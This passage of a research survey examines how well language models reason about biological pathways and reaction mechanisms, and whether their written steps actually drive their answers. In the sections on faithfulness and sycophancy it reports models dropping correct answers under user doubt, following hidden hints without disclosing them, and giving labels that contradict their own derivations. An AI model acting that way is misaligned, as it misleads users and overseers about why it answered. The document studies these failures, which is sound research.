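PertReason takes its outcomes from six large collections of single-cell experiments covering ten cell types. Kim and colleagues labelled a gene "up" or "down" if the change was statistically clear and "unchanged" if there was little sign of one, and left out the cases in between. They then built reference paths in four steps.

1. They took a database of known gene interactions and gave less weight to those involving genes with little activity in the cell type.
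2. A search program found up to four routes, each with at most four links, from the perturbation to the measured gene.
3. Where the database did not say whether a link activates or inhibits, they used the majority view in the published literature.
4. They kept only the routes whose signs multiply to the measured outcome. For an unchanged gene, they kept a route if its signal pushed the gene in a direction it could not go, such as inhibiting a gene that was already silent.

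The last step filters the reference paths so that every one fits the outcome, whether or not the signal took that path. When a gene went up or down, a path with random signs would pass the filter about half the time. If a link's sign is still unknown after the third step, the filter accepts either sign, so the same path can "explain" both a rise and a fall. The method also leaves out the simplest reason for an unchanged gene, that no signal reached it.

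A model's reason counts as correct if its links form a connected route and include at least half of the links in the reference.

### Outcomes close to chance

Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol 1,991 of the questions, without web access. In one condition, each model had only the cell type, the perturbation, the gene and some activity levels. In the other, it also had candidate routes from the database that had not yet been filtered by comparison with the outcome. The outcome score in the table is the average of the shares of "up", "down" and "unchanged" cases answered correctly, so guessing gives 0.333.

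| Model | Outcome, no routes | Outcome, with routes | Edge recall, no routes | Edge recall, with routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.338 | 0.371 | 0.137 | 0.837 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.405 | 0.386 | 0.198 | 0.750 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.440 | 0.437 | 0.225 | 0.823 |

GPT-5.6 Sol does better than chance, so it has learned a little about how cells respond. When the prompt listed the routes, its edge recall more than tripled, but its outcome score did not change. The high recall in that condition comes mostly from copying, since the prompt usually includes the links the model needs.

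The poor results are partly excusable. Some of the supplied routes imply a rise and others a fall, and the database does not give the strength of each link, so multiplying the signs correctly may not determine the net effect. The task is still at least partly solvable, since a small model that Kim and colleagues trained on it scored about 0.70.

### Right answers with wrong reasons, and the reverse

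Kim and colleagues also counted how often the answer and the reason disagreed for Qwen3-4B without extra training. The figures are percentages of all questions.

| Condition | Right answer, wrong reason | Right reason, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No routes | 26.9 | 3.2 |
| With routes | 2.6 | 52.6 |

Most of the 26.9% probably reflects lucky guesses, so it supports the parrot view less strongly than it appears to. Qwen3-4B's outcome score without routes was barely above chance. A model that guesses among three options is right about a third of the time, and if it can hardly ever produce the reference path, nearly all of those correct answers will have wrong reasons.

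The 52.6% figure also needs careful interpretation. When given the routes, Qwen3-4B gave a correct reason for 26,246 of the 29,477 questions. It answered 37% of those questions correctly, compared with 26% of the questions where its reason was wrong, so listing the right links hardly helped it answer correctly. A reason counted as correct if the model wrote down the links, which it could do without working out what they imply.

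This is the opposite of the lucky diagnoses in data pipelines, where agents named the right fault without opening the evidence. Qwen3-4B would score highly on a test that graded only the path. Kim and colleagues publish this breakdown only for models with four billion parameters, so the split could be quite different for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the expert audit does to the scores

In the audit mentioned earlier, a biology expert judged 58.1% of 160 reference paths supported, 3.1% unsupported and the rest uncertain. Support was more common for paths that began with a drug (72.5%) than for those that began with a gene edit (43.8%). The expert checked all the links in only 100 paths, and found evidence for every required link in 42. Only 27% of the paths had evidence from the same type of cell or the same conditions, which is a weakness in a benchmark about how mechanisms vary between cells.

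Doubtful reference paths don't affect the outcome scores, which come from measurements, but they make the scores for reasons much less certain. For about 42% of the questions, a model may be right when it misses the reference path or wrong when it matches it. But doubtful paths can't explain all of the low recall. A model that reproduced every supported path and no part of the others would have a recall of roughly 0.58, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.225 without the routes. It may still have given other true routes, which recall does not count.

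In the review that mixed corrupted chains with the models' own, GPT-5.4's chains averaged 0.77 out of 1 for overall biological support, and Qwen3-4B's averaged 0.57. So GPT-5.4's chains mostly agreed with known biology, but the model predicted the outcome only slightly better than chance.

### Naming the pathway and misreading the events

Biologists group interacting genes, proteins and other molecules into pathways, each with a function such as digesting sugar or sensing taste. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025) built *BioMaze*, a set of some 5,100 questions based on published experiments, to test whether models can reason about these pathways. Language models drafted the questions, and human experts rejected about 60% of those they reviewed. In one example, a drug blocks a receptor in taste cells. The cells then release less calcium internally, so they send out less of the chemical that signals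 to the nerves, which respond less to taste.

The next table gives accuracy on open-ended questions, as graded by another language model. "Perturbed" questions are about the effect of a change such as a mutation or a drug, and "normal" questions are about a natural part of the pathway. The last column is for questions about a system that has already been altered in another way. The rows marked "database" used PathSeeker, a program by the same team that lets a model browse a pathway database while it reasons.

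| Model | Normal | Perturbed | No extra intervention | Extra intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.0 | 61.5 | 67.2 | 43.2 |
| GPT-3.5, database | 67.5 | 64.3 | 66.9 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 57.2 | 61.5 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, database | 61.7 | 60.8 | 61.3 | 60.6 |

Without the database, both models did worse when the pathway had been perturbed. The parrot view predicts this, since texts describe how a pathway normally works far more often than how it works after two separate changes. On true/false questions, where guessing gives 50%, the models scored between 54% and 65% when they reasoned step by step. Perturbations had a less consistent effect on these questions, and in one comparison GPT-3.5 did slightly better on the perturbed ones.

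With the help of a biology PhD student, Zhao and colleagues sorted 200 of the wrong answers by hand. When models reasoned without the database, the most common error was identifying the right pathway but misjudging what happened within it, as Qwen3-4B did with LZIC. The next most common was leaving out an important step or branch. With the database, models misjudged events much less often, and omissions became the main problem. Some of the errors that looked like bad reasoning therefore probably came from missing knowledge, because looking up the links would not help a model that could not reason from them.

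Browsing helped these models on altered systems, whereas the routes in PertReason's prompts did not help GPT-5.6 Sol predict outcomes. One difference is that a model using PathSeeker can look up the link it needs, while PertReason's prompts contain a fixed set of routes that may conflict. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B are very old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the larger models of the time, up to GPT-4, showed the same gap between normal and altered systems.

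### Explaining a whole pathway

*BIOME-Bench* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests more recent models on two tasks. In one, the model gets two molecules, their states and the conditions, and picks the relation between the molecules from a fixed list of labels such as "activates", "inhibits" and "leads to". In the other, it gets a description of a pathway and a list of molecules that changed in an experiment, and has to explain how they are connected.

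One explanation concerns osteoclasts, the cells that break down bone. A drug inhibits the gene SGK1, which normally leads to the activation of STAT3. STAT3 raises MYCL, MYCL raises CTSK, and CTSK helps the cells break down bone. By the rule of signs, the drug should lower CTSK:

(−1) × (+1) × (+1) × (+1) = −1

The input for this example nevertheless lists CTSK's activity as promoted and MYCL's as reduced. The CTSK label seems to describe what MYCL normally does to CTSK instead of what happened after the drug, so a model that reasons carefully would have trouble with it. Two of the project's collaborators checked 50 sampled items and passed all of them, but they checked only for agreement with the abstracts of the source papers, and this example agrees with its abstract.

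The table shows four of the ten models. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, gave the scores out of 5 by comparing each explanation with the one from the source paper. The last column is the percentage of the paper's relations that the explanation included.

| Model | Right relation (%) | Causal reasoning (of 5) | Biological outcomes covered (of 5) | Relations included (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54.7 | 4.58 | 3.68 | 37.5 |
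| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.3 | 4.57 | 3.60 | 41.1 |
| S1-Base-671B | 54.7 | 4.48 | 4.02 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.8 | 3.26 | 3.00 | 45.4 |

All ten models chose the right relation between 42% and 55% of the time, but some of their errors may be minor because the labels overlap. When the answer was "regulates", models often chose "activates", "inhibits" or "leads to", any of which could describe the same fact more specifically. They also confused "leads to" with "activates" and "inhibits". If the published counts cover all ten models, these mix-ups make up nearly a third of the errors. Choosing "activates" when the answer was "inhibits" would be a real mistake about the mechanism, but that was not one of the main mix-ups.

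GPT-5.2's explanations scored 4.58 for causal reasoning but contained only slightly more than a third of the relations in the source papers. The gap could mean the judge was lenient. Wei and colleagues tested the judge with paraphrases of the correct explanations and with versions that had swapped molecules or relations. The paraphrases averaged 4.92 for causal reasoning and the corrupted versions 3.17, so the judge detects errors but still gives wrong explanations fairly high scores. Qwen3-32B's explanations scored 3.26, barely higher than the corrupted ones.

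The low share of relations may also not be the models' fault, because each reference comes from one paper and the list of molecules doesn't show which mechanism that paper reports.

### Steps and intermediates in a reaction

In chemistry, a mechanism has a stricter meaning. It is the series of elementary steps that make up a reaction, and a few bonds form or break in each step. Molecules that one step produces and a later step uses up are called intermediates. For example, the reaction of tert-butyl chloride with water replaces the chlorine with an OH group in three steps.

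1. The chlorine leaves with a pair of electrons, and the carbon it was attached to becomes positively charged.
2. A water molecule attaches to that carbon.
3. The attached water loses a proton, which leaves an alcohol.

The charged molecules formed in steps 1 and 2 are the intermediates. A model can predict the alcohol without knowing any of this.

In early 2025, researchers did not expect models to write reaction mechanisms. Bran, Neukomm and colleagues (2025), in *Chemical reasoning in LLMs unlocks steerable synthesis planning and reaction mechanism elucidation*, noted that models analysed chemistry well but often produced invalid structures. They therefore had a program propose the steps and a model rate them. For each step in 12 reactions, the model scored the true step and five alternatives. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, scored the true step highest for every step of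 the three easiest reactions and for 42% of the steps in the hardest, compared with 17% by chance. The model was always shown the correct earlier steps, so an early mistake could not affect later ones.

### Writing the mechanism out

In *oMeBench* (Xu and Zhang, 2025), models have to write the steps of each reaction themselves. It has more than 10,000 annotated steps, but most are for training, and the test set has 196 reactions with 858 steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the reactions from textbooks and databases, and experts had to correct 189 of the 196.

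For each step, the model picks a type from a list of 30 and writes the resulting intermediate in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of text. A program then lines up the model's steps with the reference steps. It can skip a step on either side for a small penalty, so one omission doesn't make every later step count as wrong. Each reference step is weighted by importance, and the weights add up to 1. The model gets a step's weight only if both the type and the intermediate are right.

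Suppose the three steps above had weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A model that wrote the first two correctly and left out the third would score 0.8. If it also gave the second step the wrong type, it would score 0.5, even if the molecule in that step was right. A more lenient version of the score gives partial credit for an intermediate that resembles the correct one.

The table gives results from a 2026 revision, all out of 100. The last four columns use the strict score.

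| Model | Valid structures | Right step types | All reactions | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2 | 63.5 | 47.6 | 71.5 | 44.1 | 32.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2 | 66.6 | 42.6 | 59.6 | 41.2 | 25.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.0 | 61.6 | 41.4 | 60.7 | 39.6 | 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.2 | 53.1 | 29.1 | 37.7 | 30.0 | 11.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78.2 | 31.5 | 12.9 | 25.1 | 11.7 | 1.8 |

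Nearly all the structures the leading models produce are valid, so these models have largely overcome the problem that Bran and colleagues worked around, but a valid structure can still be wrong. GPT-5.5 gave the right type for two thirds of the steps, more than any other model, but fell behind Gemini 3.1 Pro when the molecule also had to be right. Only about 20 reactions are hard, so small differences in the last column mean little.

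Textbooks cover these mechanisms, but mostly as drawings with curved arrows, so a model may seldom have seen the intermediates written out as text. Reporting bias could therefore affect chemistry as well, even though chemists publish the steps.

Xu and Zhang classified the errors of Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model. Invalid or inconsistent structures made up 35.4% of the errors, such as when part of a molecule changed between steps but should have stayed the same. Skipped steps made up 20.8%. In one example, a model reached the right product through implausible steps, including the needless removal of a proton, so grading only the product would have missed these errors.

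Asking models to reason step by step brought no measurable improvement. Showing them three similar reactions with full mechanisms improved their results, while three random ones helped little. Xu and Zhang conclude that examples help models retrieve and adapt patterns they already have, which would support the view that models hold usable knowledge. But the team generated the pool of examples by varying the side groups of reactions based largely on the test set. A "similar" example could easily be the same named reaction on a slightly different molecule, so that the model only had to copy the mechanism.

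### Balancing every step

Chemical reactions neither create nor destroy atoms or electrons. For example, tert-butyl chloride has no overall charge, so if the chlorine leaves with a negative charge, what remains must be positive. A mechanism that shows the remainder as neutral has added an electron. Reference mechanisms must follow this rule at every step in FukuyamaBench but not in oMeBench. In *Learning Mechanistic Reasoning for Chemical Reactions with Large Language Models*, Dang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used software and expert review to enforce the rule.

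The benchmark contains 319 problems and 1,997 steps from a Japanese workbook. Set A covers the fundamentals, Set B is at about graduate level, and Set C comes from working research laboratories. The conservation check applies only to the reference, not to models' answers. A model's pathway passes if it matches the reference at a series of checkpoints, which are the molecules formed when important bonds or groups change. Routine proton transfers, which chemists often leave out, don't count separately, so a model isn't penalised for omitting them.

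The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a single attempt. In the first task, the model is given one intermediate and predicts the next. In the others, it writes the whole pathway, with or without being given the final product.

| Task | Model | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step | GPT-5 | 34.5 | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| Next step | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 49.8 | 42.9 | 32.7 |
| Pathway, product given | GPT-5 | 21.8 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
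| Pathway, product given | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 44.9 | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Pathway and product | GPT-5 | 10.0 | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| Pathway and product | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 22.3 | 7.8 | 1.0 |

Dang and colleagues write that all models fall below 5% on Set B in both pathway tasks, but they report scores of 7.8% and 20.6% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. Gemini was well ahead of GPT-5 on Sets A and B. Both models beat FlowER, a specialised program for predicting mechanisms, which got 5.1% of Set A's pathways and products right. On Set C, a single problem changes a model's score by almost a percentage point, so the differences between models are mostly noise.

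Whole pathways are much harder for models to predict than single steps. Dang and colleagues infer that many errors come from building a long sequence rather than from failing to recognise a step. Elimination steps, in which part of a molecule breaks away, are an extreme case. Gemini predicted 35.4% of them correctly one at a time, but only 1.5% when it had to predict the full pathway and product.

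Errors accumulating from step to step could explain much of this gap. The published figures imply an average of about 3.2 checkpoints per problem in Set A, 3.5 in Set B and 4.5 in Set C. If Gemini got each checkpoint right as often as it got single steps right, it would complete about 11% of the pathways in Set A, 5% in Set B and 1% in Set C. It actually completed 22%, 8% and 1%. The comparison is rough because a checkpoint can cover several elementary steps, but Gemini doesn't seem to have any difficulty with long chains beyond the chance of a mistake at each step.

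Giving Gemini the product doubled its score on Set A, from 22.3% to 44.9%. But a model that gets each molecule right half the time would roughly double its score just by having one fewer to predict. So there is little sign that Gemini used the product as a clue to the route, as a chemist would by working backward from it.

Exact matching may also be too strict, since some reactions have more than one plausible mechanism, as Dang and colleagues acknowledge. Gemini matched the reference at least once in eight attempts on 39.7% of Set A problems. A chemist could use the eight answers as candidates but would still need a way to tell which one was right.

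GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro are older than the leading models in Xu and Zhang's table, which themselves have successors. On oMeBench's hard reactions, the strict score rose from 16.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 32.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If errors simply accumulate along a pathway, such gains should raise scores for whole pathways even faster.

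## Whether the stated steps produce the model's answer

A model that writes out a correct reaction mechanism may have recalled the product first and fitted the steps to it. Checking the steps against a textbook can confirm that they are right, but not that the model used them to reach its answer. Readers tend to confuse whether the stated mechanism is true with whether it determined the model's answer.

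### True steps and steps the model used

Suppose someone asks a model whether planting grass on a bare hillside will reduce flooding in the village below, and the right answer is yes. There are four possibilities.

- The steps are true and determined the answer. The model works out that roots loosen the soil, so more rain soaks in and less runs off, and it concludes yes. The user can plan with these steps, and can expect a different answer about ground that is already waterlogged.
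- The steps are true but did not determine the answer. The model says yes because texts often recommend planting against floods, then adds the same correct steps. The user can still plan with the steps, but the model may also say yes about waterlogged ground.
- The steps are false and determined the answer. The model reasons that roots seal the soil, so more rain runs off, and it answers no. The user can't rely on the answer, but can see where it went wrong, and correcting the step should correct the answer.
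- The steps are false and did not determine the answer. The model says yes by association and explains that grass drinks a storm's rain within minutes. The answer happens to be right, but the user needs other evidence for it and can't use the explanation at all.

A user can't tell from the text alone whether the stated steps produced the model's answer. Finding out requires an experiment on the model, whereas an expert or a reliable source can check whether the steps are true. Someone designing flood defences mainly needs true steps, but someone who wants the model to assess a hundred hillsides unsupervised also needs its answers to depend on those steps.

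*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a convincing explanation can hide other factors that produced the answer. This can happen even when the answer is correct, as it did with the agents that diagnosed data pipelines without opening the evidence. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between how faithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was right, but answers tended to be less faithful to the written steps when the model was less certain of them, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.80.

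### Changing a step to see whether the answer follows

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) chose tasks in which the model first writes an intermediate structure that determines the answer by rule. They then altered the structure and checked whether the answer changed to match.

In one example, a short computer program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. The model has to write an execution trace, a list of the values at each line, and then give the output. For an input of 3, the process goes like this:

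1. The model writes x = 3 and y = 4, and answers 8.
2. The researchers change y = 4 to y = 7 and leave the program and the input alone.
3. The model sees the altered trace and gives the output again.

If the answer depends on the trace, it should now be 14. A model that works directly from the program will say 8 again.

Let m be the structure the model wrote, C(m) the answer that follows from it by rule, and y the model's answer. Let m′ be the altered structure and y′ the answer the model gives after seeing it. For N cases, the two main scores are

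Consistency before = (number of cases where y = C(m)) / N

Consistency before and after = (number of cases where y = C(m) and y′ = C(m′)) / N

A high consistency score before the change doesn't prove that the model relied on the structure. In the example, a model answers 8 whether it uses its trace or ignores it, so its answer matches the trace either way. The two answers differ only when the trace and the program disagree.

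### Twelve models on four tasks

Somov and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Falcon and Gemma families. They turned off Qwen's reasoning mode, so the results provide little evidence about models that reason at length before answering. The table shows percentages averaged over the 12 models.

| Benchmark | Structure the model writes | Cases | Consistent before | Consistent after | Both |
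|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (grading chemistry answers) | True/false checklist | 1,233 | 63 | 58 | 46 |
| AVeriTeC (checking claims) | Yes/no answers to sub-questions | 178 | 70 | 55 | 46 |
| TabFact (checking statements against tables) | Database-style query | 1,252 | 29 | 48 | 22 |
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | Execution trace | 788 | 46 | 30 | 23 |

Somov and colleagues emphasise the difference between the "before" and "both" columns, which is 18 to 24 points on three of the benchmarks. They conclude that the structures influence the answers but don't reliably determine them. However, part of this difference would appear even in a model that always tried to follow the structure. If such a model applied the rule correctly 70% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would pass both checks 49% of the time.

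Comparing consistency before and after the change avoids this problem. Consistency fell by about 15 points on AVeriTeC and CRUXEval but by only 5 on RiceChem, and it rose on TabFact. RiceChem grades depend on adding up the checklist, so a model can hardly grade an answer without it. On AVeriTeC, models can judge the claim without the sub-questions, and they were right 82% of the time when they did.

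The clearest evidence that models answer without using their own steps comes from the Qwen models on CRUXEval. The smallest was consistent in 26% of cases both before and after the change. The largest fell from 74% to 17%, presumably because it could work out the output from the program without the trace. Ignoring the trace isn't exactly a mistake, since the program does return 8, but it means a more capable model's trace can be less reliable as evidence of what produced its answer.

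Experts are more likely to want to correct a wrong structure. In one case, Qwen-3 8B lowered its grade for a student's chemistry answer from 6 points to the correct 2 after the researchers fixed its checklist. But models generally followed corrections less often than changes that introduced an error. A doctor who fixes one item in a model's diagnostic checklist therefore can't assume that the diagnosis will change. The comparison is slightly biased against the models, because only cases they had already got wrong needed correcting, and those were probably harder.

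### Telling the model to follow the structure

If a program makes y equal 4 but the trace beneath it gives y = 7, a model may reasonably treat the trace as the mistake. Somov and colleagues therefore tried prompts warning that someone might have altered the structure and instructing the model to trust it over everything else. They describe the gains as limited and inconsistent, and overall they were. On CRUXEval, Qwen-3 8B passed both checks in 30% of cases with every prompt. But on AVeriTeC, the strongest wording raised Qwen-3 32B from 50% to 76% and Llama 3.1 70B from 59% to 75%. Some of the AVeriTeC failures seem to have come from uncertainty about which source to trust.

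Results improved when the model passed its structure to a tool that applied the rule, and the difference between "before" and "both" usually fell below 3 points. The model then only has to copy the structure it was given, so this doesn't show that it would rely on the structure without the tool. The tool is still practical where a rule exists, much like reading the answer from GPT-4o's causal graph of a story instead of asking GPT-4o again.

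Somov and colleagues also trained Qwen-3 8B to follow altered structures. After training, the model passed both checks 73% of the time on RiceChem, up from 52%. On AVeriTeC, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, but the rate at which it passed both checks went from 31% to 29%, so a model can get much better at a task without depending more on its stated steps.

None of these structures explains how something happens in the world. An execution trace comes closest, because each line produces the next, but few real mechanisms follow a rule exact enough to determine the outcome. Even if a tester changes "the soil hardened" to "the soil stayed loose", a model could still reasonably predict a flood from heavy rain.

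### When the derivation and the verdict disagree

A model can also contradict its own steps when nobody has altered them. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) reports this from pilot experiments on causal claims. Suppose patients who receive a certain drug die more often, but doctors give it mainly to the sickest patients. A model may write that the severity of the illness explains the deaths, then label the claim that the drug kills people "valid".

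According to Chang, the final label contradicted the derivation particularly when the user argued for the wrong answer. In these cases, the derivation disputed the user's view but the label adopted it. Chang doesn't say how often this happened, so the pilot experiments show only that such contradictions can occur.

The main experiments measured how stable five models' verdicts were when they judged 304 short cases about interventions as "valid" or "flawed". In one version, the user called the conclusion obvious and said that colleagues agreed. This hardly changed most models' verdicts, although the paper's introduction describes reversals under social pressure as a main finding. In another version, the user responded to every answer, right or wrong, by saying they suspected it was inaccurate and asking the model to rethink.

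| Model | Correct at first | Correct at the end | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8 | 84.5 | 12.7 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0 | 61.5 | 37.9 | 33.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7 | 27.3 | 75.2 | 100.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6 | 20.7 | 75.8 | 5.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8 | 87.2 | 20.7 | 100.0 |

With only two labels, any change to a wrong answer corrects it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed all its wrong answers and three quarters of its right ones, which looks more like yielding than reconsidering. GPT-5.2, the newest model here, was much more selective about which answers it changed, but its answers were still slightly worse overall afterward.

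These reversals are sometimes hard to distinguish from the disagreement in the pilot experiments, but they are weaker evidence about stated steps. The prompt asked for one-word answers, so there were no stated steps for the answer to contradict. The results do show that a model may change a correct answer when a user questions it, even if the user offers no new evidence.

Chang proposes using a second model as a judge. The judge doesn't know the right answer and checks only whether the first model's answer follows from its derivation. If it doesn't, the first model has to try again and is told to be sceptical and ignore the user's hints. On 500 maths problems with misleading hints, GPT-5.1 adopted the hint 11.4% of the time when it reasoned step by step, and never under this procedure. Chang didn't test the parts of the procedure separately, so the instruction to ignore hints may account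 for much of the drop.

The judge can catch a label that contradicts the model's stated steps, but a model will pass if its steps are wrong and its label follows from them. A model will also pass if it picks the label first and then writes steps to match. Passing therefore doesn't show that the steps are true or that they determined the label.

### What drives the answers of reasoning models

Researchers first measured this problem in 2023, on models that are now obsolete. They planted hints in prompts, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B, and found that the models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews later tests and describes reasoning models as more faithful than others but far from perfect. In a 2025 test it cites, reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

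*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains such failures in causal terms. The written reasoning should be a mediator between the prompt and the answer, and this requires three things:

- Sufficiency: the reasoning contains enough to determine the answer.
- Completeness: it includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer. An unmentioned hint breaks this condition.
- Necessity: the model needs the reasoning and doesn't answer directly from the prompt. A model that ignores its trace and works from the program breaks this one.

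Models can also reach right answers after writing wrong steps. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) takes such cases as a sign that the model may have used computations it didn't write down.

A more detailed method measures the effect of each step. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had small Qwen models solve maths problems, then restarted each solution 50 times from every step to see how much that step changed the model's chance of reaching the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model began two steps by considering a possible error. One step made no difference, but in the other the model found a wrong sign, which raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

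Such steps were rare. When Qwen3-1.7B worked without its reasoning mode, about 2% of its steps changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. The other 98% may still matter, because writing down a necessary calculation hardly changes the chance if the model almost always carries it out correctly.

Du and colleagues also found that, with reasoning mode on, the share of solutions likely to end correctly from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They infer that reasoning mode helps mainly because the model has effectively solved more problems before it begins its response. That inference seems too strong. Every restart includes fresh reasoning, so a high chance of success at the start may only mean that the model reliably reasons its way to the answer.

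Their experiment with hints is more convincing. Qwen3-1.7B judged 100 everyday moral disputes in which most people thought the author was in the wrong, with and without a hint that the author was not in the wrong. The hint raised the share of answers siding with the author from 37% to 95% and lowered the share of responses in which at least one step mattered from 58% to 15%. The hint seems to have determined the verdict in most cases, regardless of the steps the model wrote.

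This model is very small, and outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment on the leading models. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries of the reasoning instead of the original text. The original reasoning could be faithful and its summary unfaithful, or the reverse.

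### Whether readers notice a wrong explanation

No experiment seems to have tested whether readers can tell a model's correct causal explanation from a plausible wrong one. The study in which students judged climate chains comes close, but it didn't include deliberately broken chains. Experiments on other topics give some idea of what such a test might show.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one moral judgment about an image and a short text, along with the model's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error and how much they agreed with the judgment, on a scale of 1 to 7.

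| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error (%) | Agreement with the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5 | 4.21 |
| Missing step | 39.4 | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66.3 | 3.38 |

Missing steps were the hardest to notice and barely affected agreement. This is worrying for causal explanations, because a chain that skips a mediator still sounds complete. Readers also reported fewer errors when the wording was confident. They may do even worse with causal explanations, because in this study they could check invented details against the picture, and the question prompted them to look for errors.

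Palod and colleagues tested whether explanations help people judge answers they can't check. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight hard maths and science problems each, with four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek R1. The participants were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw a different kind of explanation.

| What readers saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
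|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

In the paper's table, showing people the full reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so it helped a little. This is milder than the abstract's claim that reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. People accepted wrong answers least often when shown arguments for and against, but each figure is based on only about 100 judgments, so the 7-point improvement over showing the answer alone could be chance.

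When readers found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but their judgments were right only 56% of the time.

People can be persuaded even on everyday matters. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 plausibility ratings of 200 answers to common-sense questions. Arguments written by a model shifted the ratings in both directions, and could make implausible answers seem more likely. Sources may protect people from wrong answers better than explanations do. According to Palod and colleagues, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones.

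Readers do even worse at telling which steps a model used. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed single sentences from the reasoning of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen-3 on simple maths problems and recorded whether a later sentence changed. Eighty people then had to pick which of four earlier sentences had changed the later one when removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On the 25 questions where at least half chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of the time.

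Levy and colleagues tested only how removing a sentence from a model's reasoning affected the next sentence. In one problem about a man running sprints, the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Few readers would guess that, but the test may exaggerate how badly readers misunderstand the reasoning, because removing this kind of remark can change the next sentence without changing the model's answer.

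Du and colleagues measured the effects of steps on the final answer and used language models trained for the task as judges. Of the 0.5% of steps that the judges rated most important, 55% to 60% mattered when the solution was wrong, but only 8% to 16% did when it was right.

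## Whether training on the steps closes the gap

A model may give right answers with wrong steps because nothing in its training corrected the steps. An outcome reward scores only the final answer, so a lucky guess scores as high as sound reasoning. Step-level supervision also scores or corrects the steps. If this fixes the steps, and the improvement carries over to new cases, the failures come from how developers train models rather than from a fixed limit on what models can do.

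If the parrot view is right, training could still bring some improvement, since a model can memorise new causal chains as well as new cause-effect pairs, but the improvement should fade as cases become less like those in training. If models already have usable knowledge of mechanisms, a checklist in the prompt should help even without retraining.

### Restarting from the first wrong step

An early mistake can make the later steps wrong. Suppose an air-handling unit, the machine that cools a building's air, blows warm air although its controller is set to full cooling. A model correctly notes the warm air, infers that too much chilled water is flowing, and concludes that the cooling valve is stuck open, when it is actually stuck shut. The wrong conclusion follows from the inference about water flow, so that is the step to correct.

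Zhang, Wang and Liu (2026), in *CausalOPD*, built a training method on this idea. A large model, Qwen3.7-max, teaches a small one, Qwen3-8B. For each training case, the teacher has the correct conclusion and a set of rules about the field, such as how faults spread through a cooling system. The training works like this:

1. The student imitates worked examples that the teacher has checked against the rules and revised.
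2. The student tries cases by itself, labelling each step as evidence, mechanism or conclusion.
3. The teacher marks each step as verified, violated (it contradicts a rule) or unresolved (the rules or the evidence can't settle it), and finds the first violated step. If any earlier step is unresolved, the method skips that attempt.
4. The student keeps the verified steps and tries several continuations from there. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, favours continuations that repair the mistake and reach the right conclusion.

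The student then makes new attempts, and the process repeats. Training focuses first on errors in evidence, then in mechanisms, and finally in conclusions.

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate student for each of three fields: faults in air-handling units, respiratory diagnoses and insider-trading cases. The table gives the percentages of paths and conclusions that were correct. A path counts as correct only if every step in it is verified.

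| Model or training | Paths, industrial | Paths, clinical | Paths, legal | Paths, average | Conclusions, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 23.0 | 20.5 | 35.3 | 26.3 | 37.6 |
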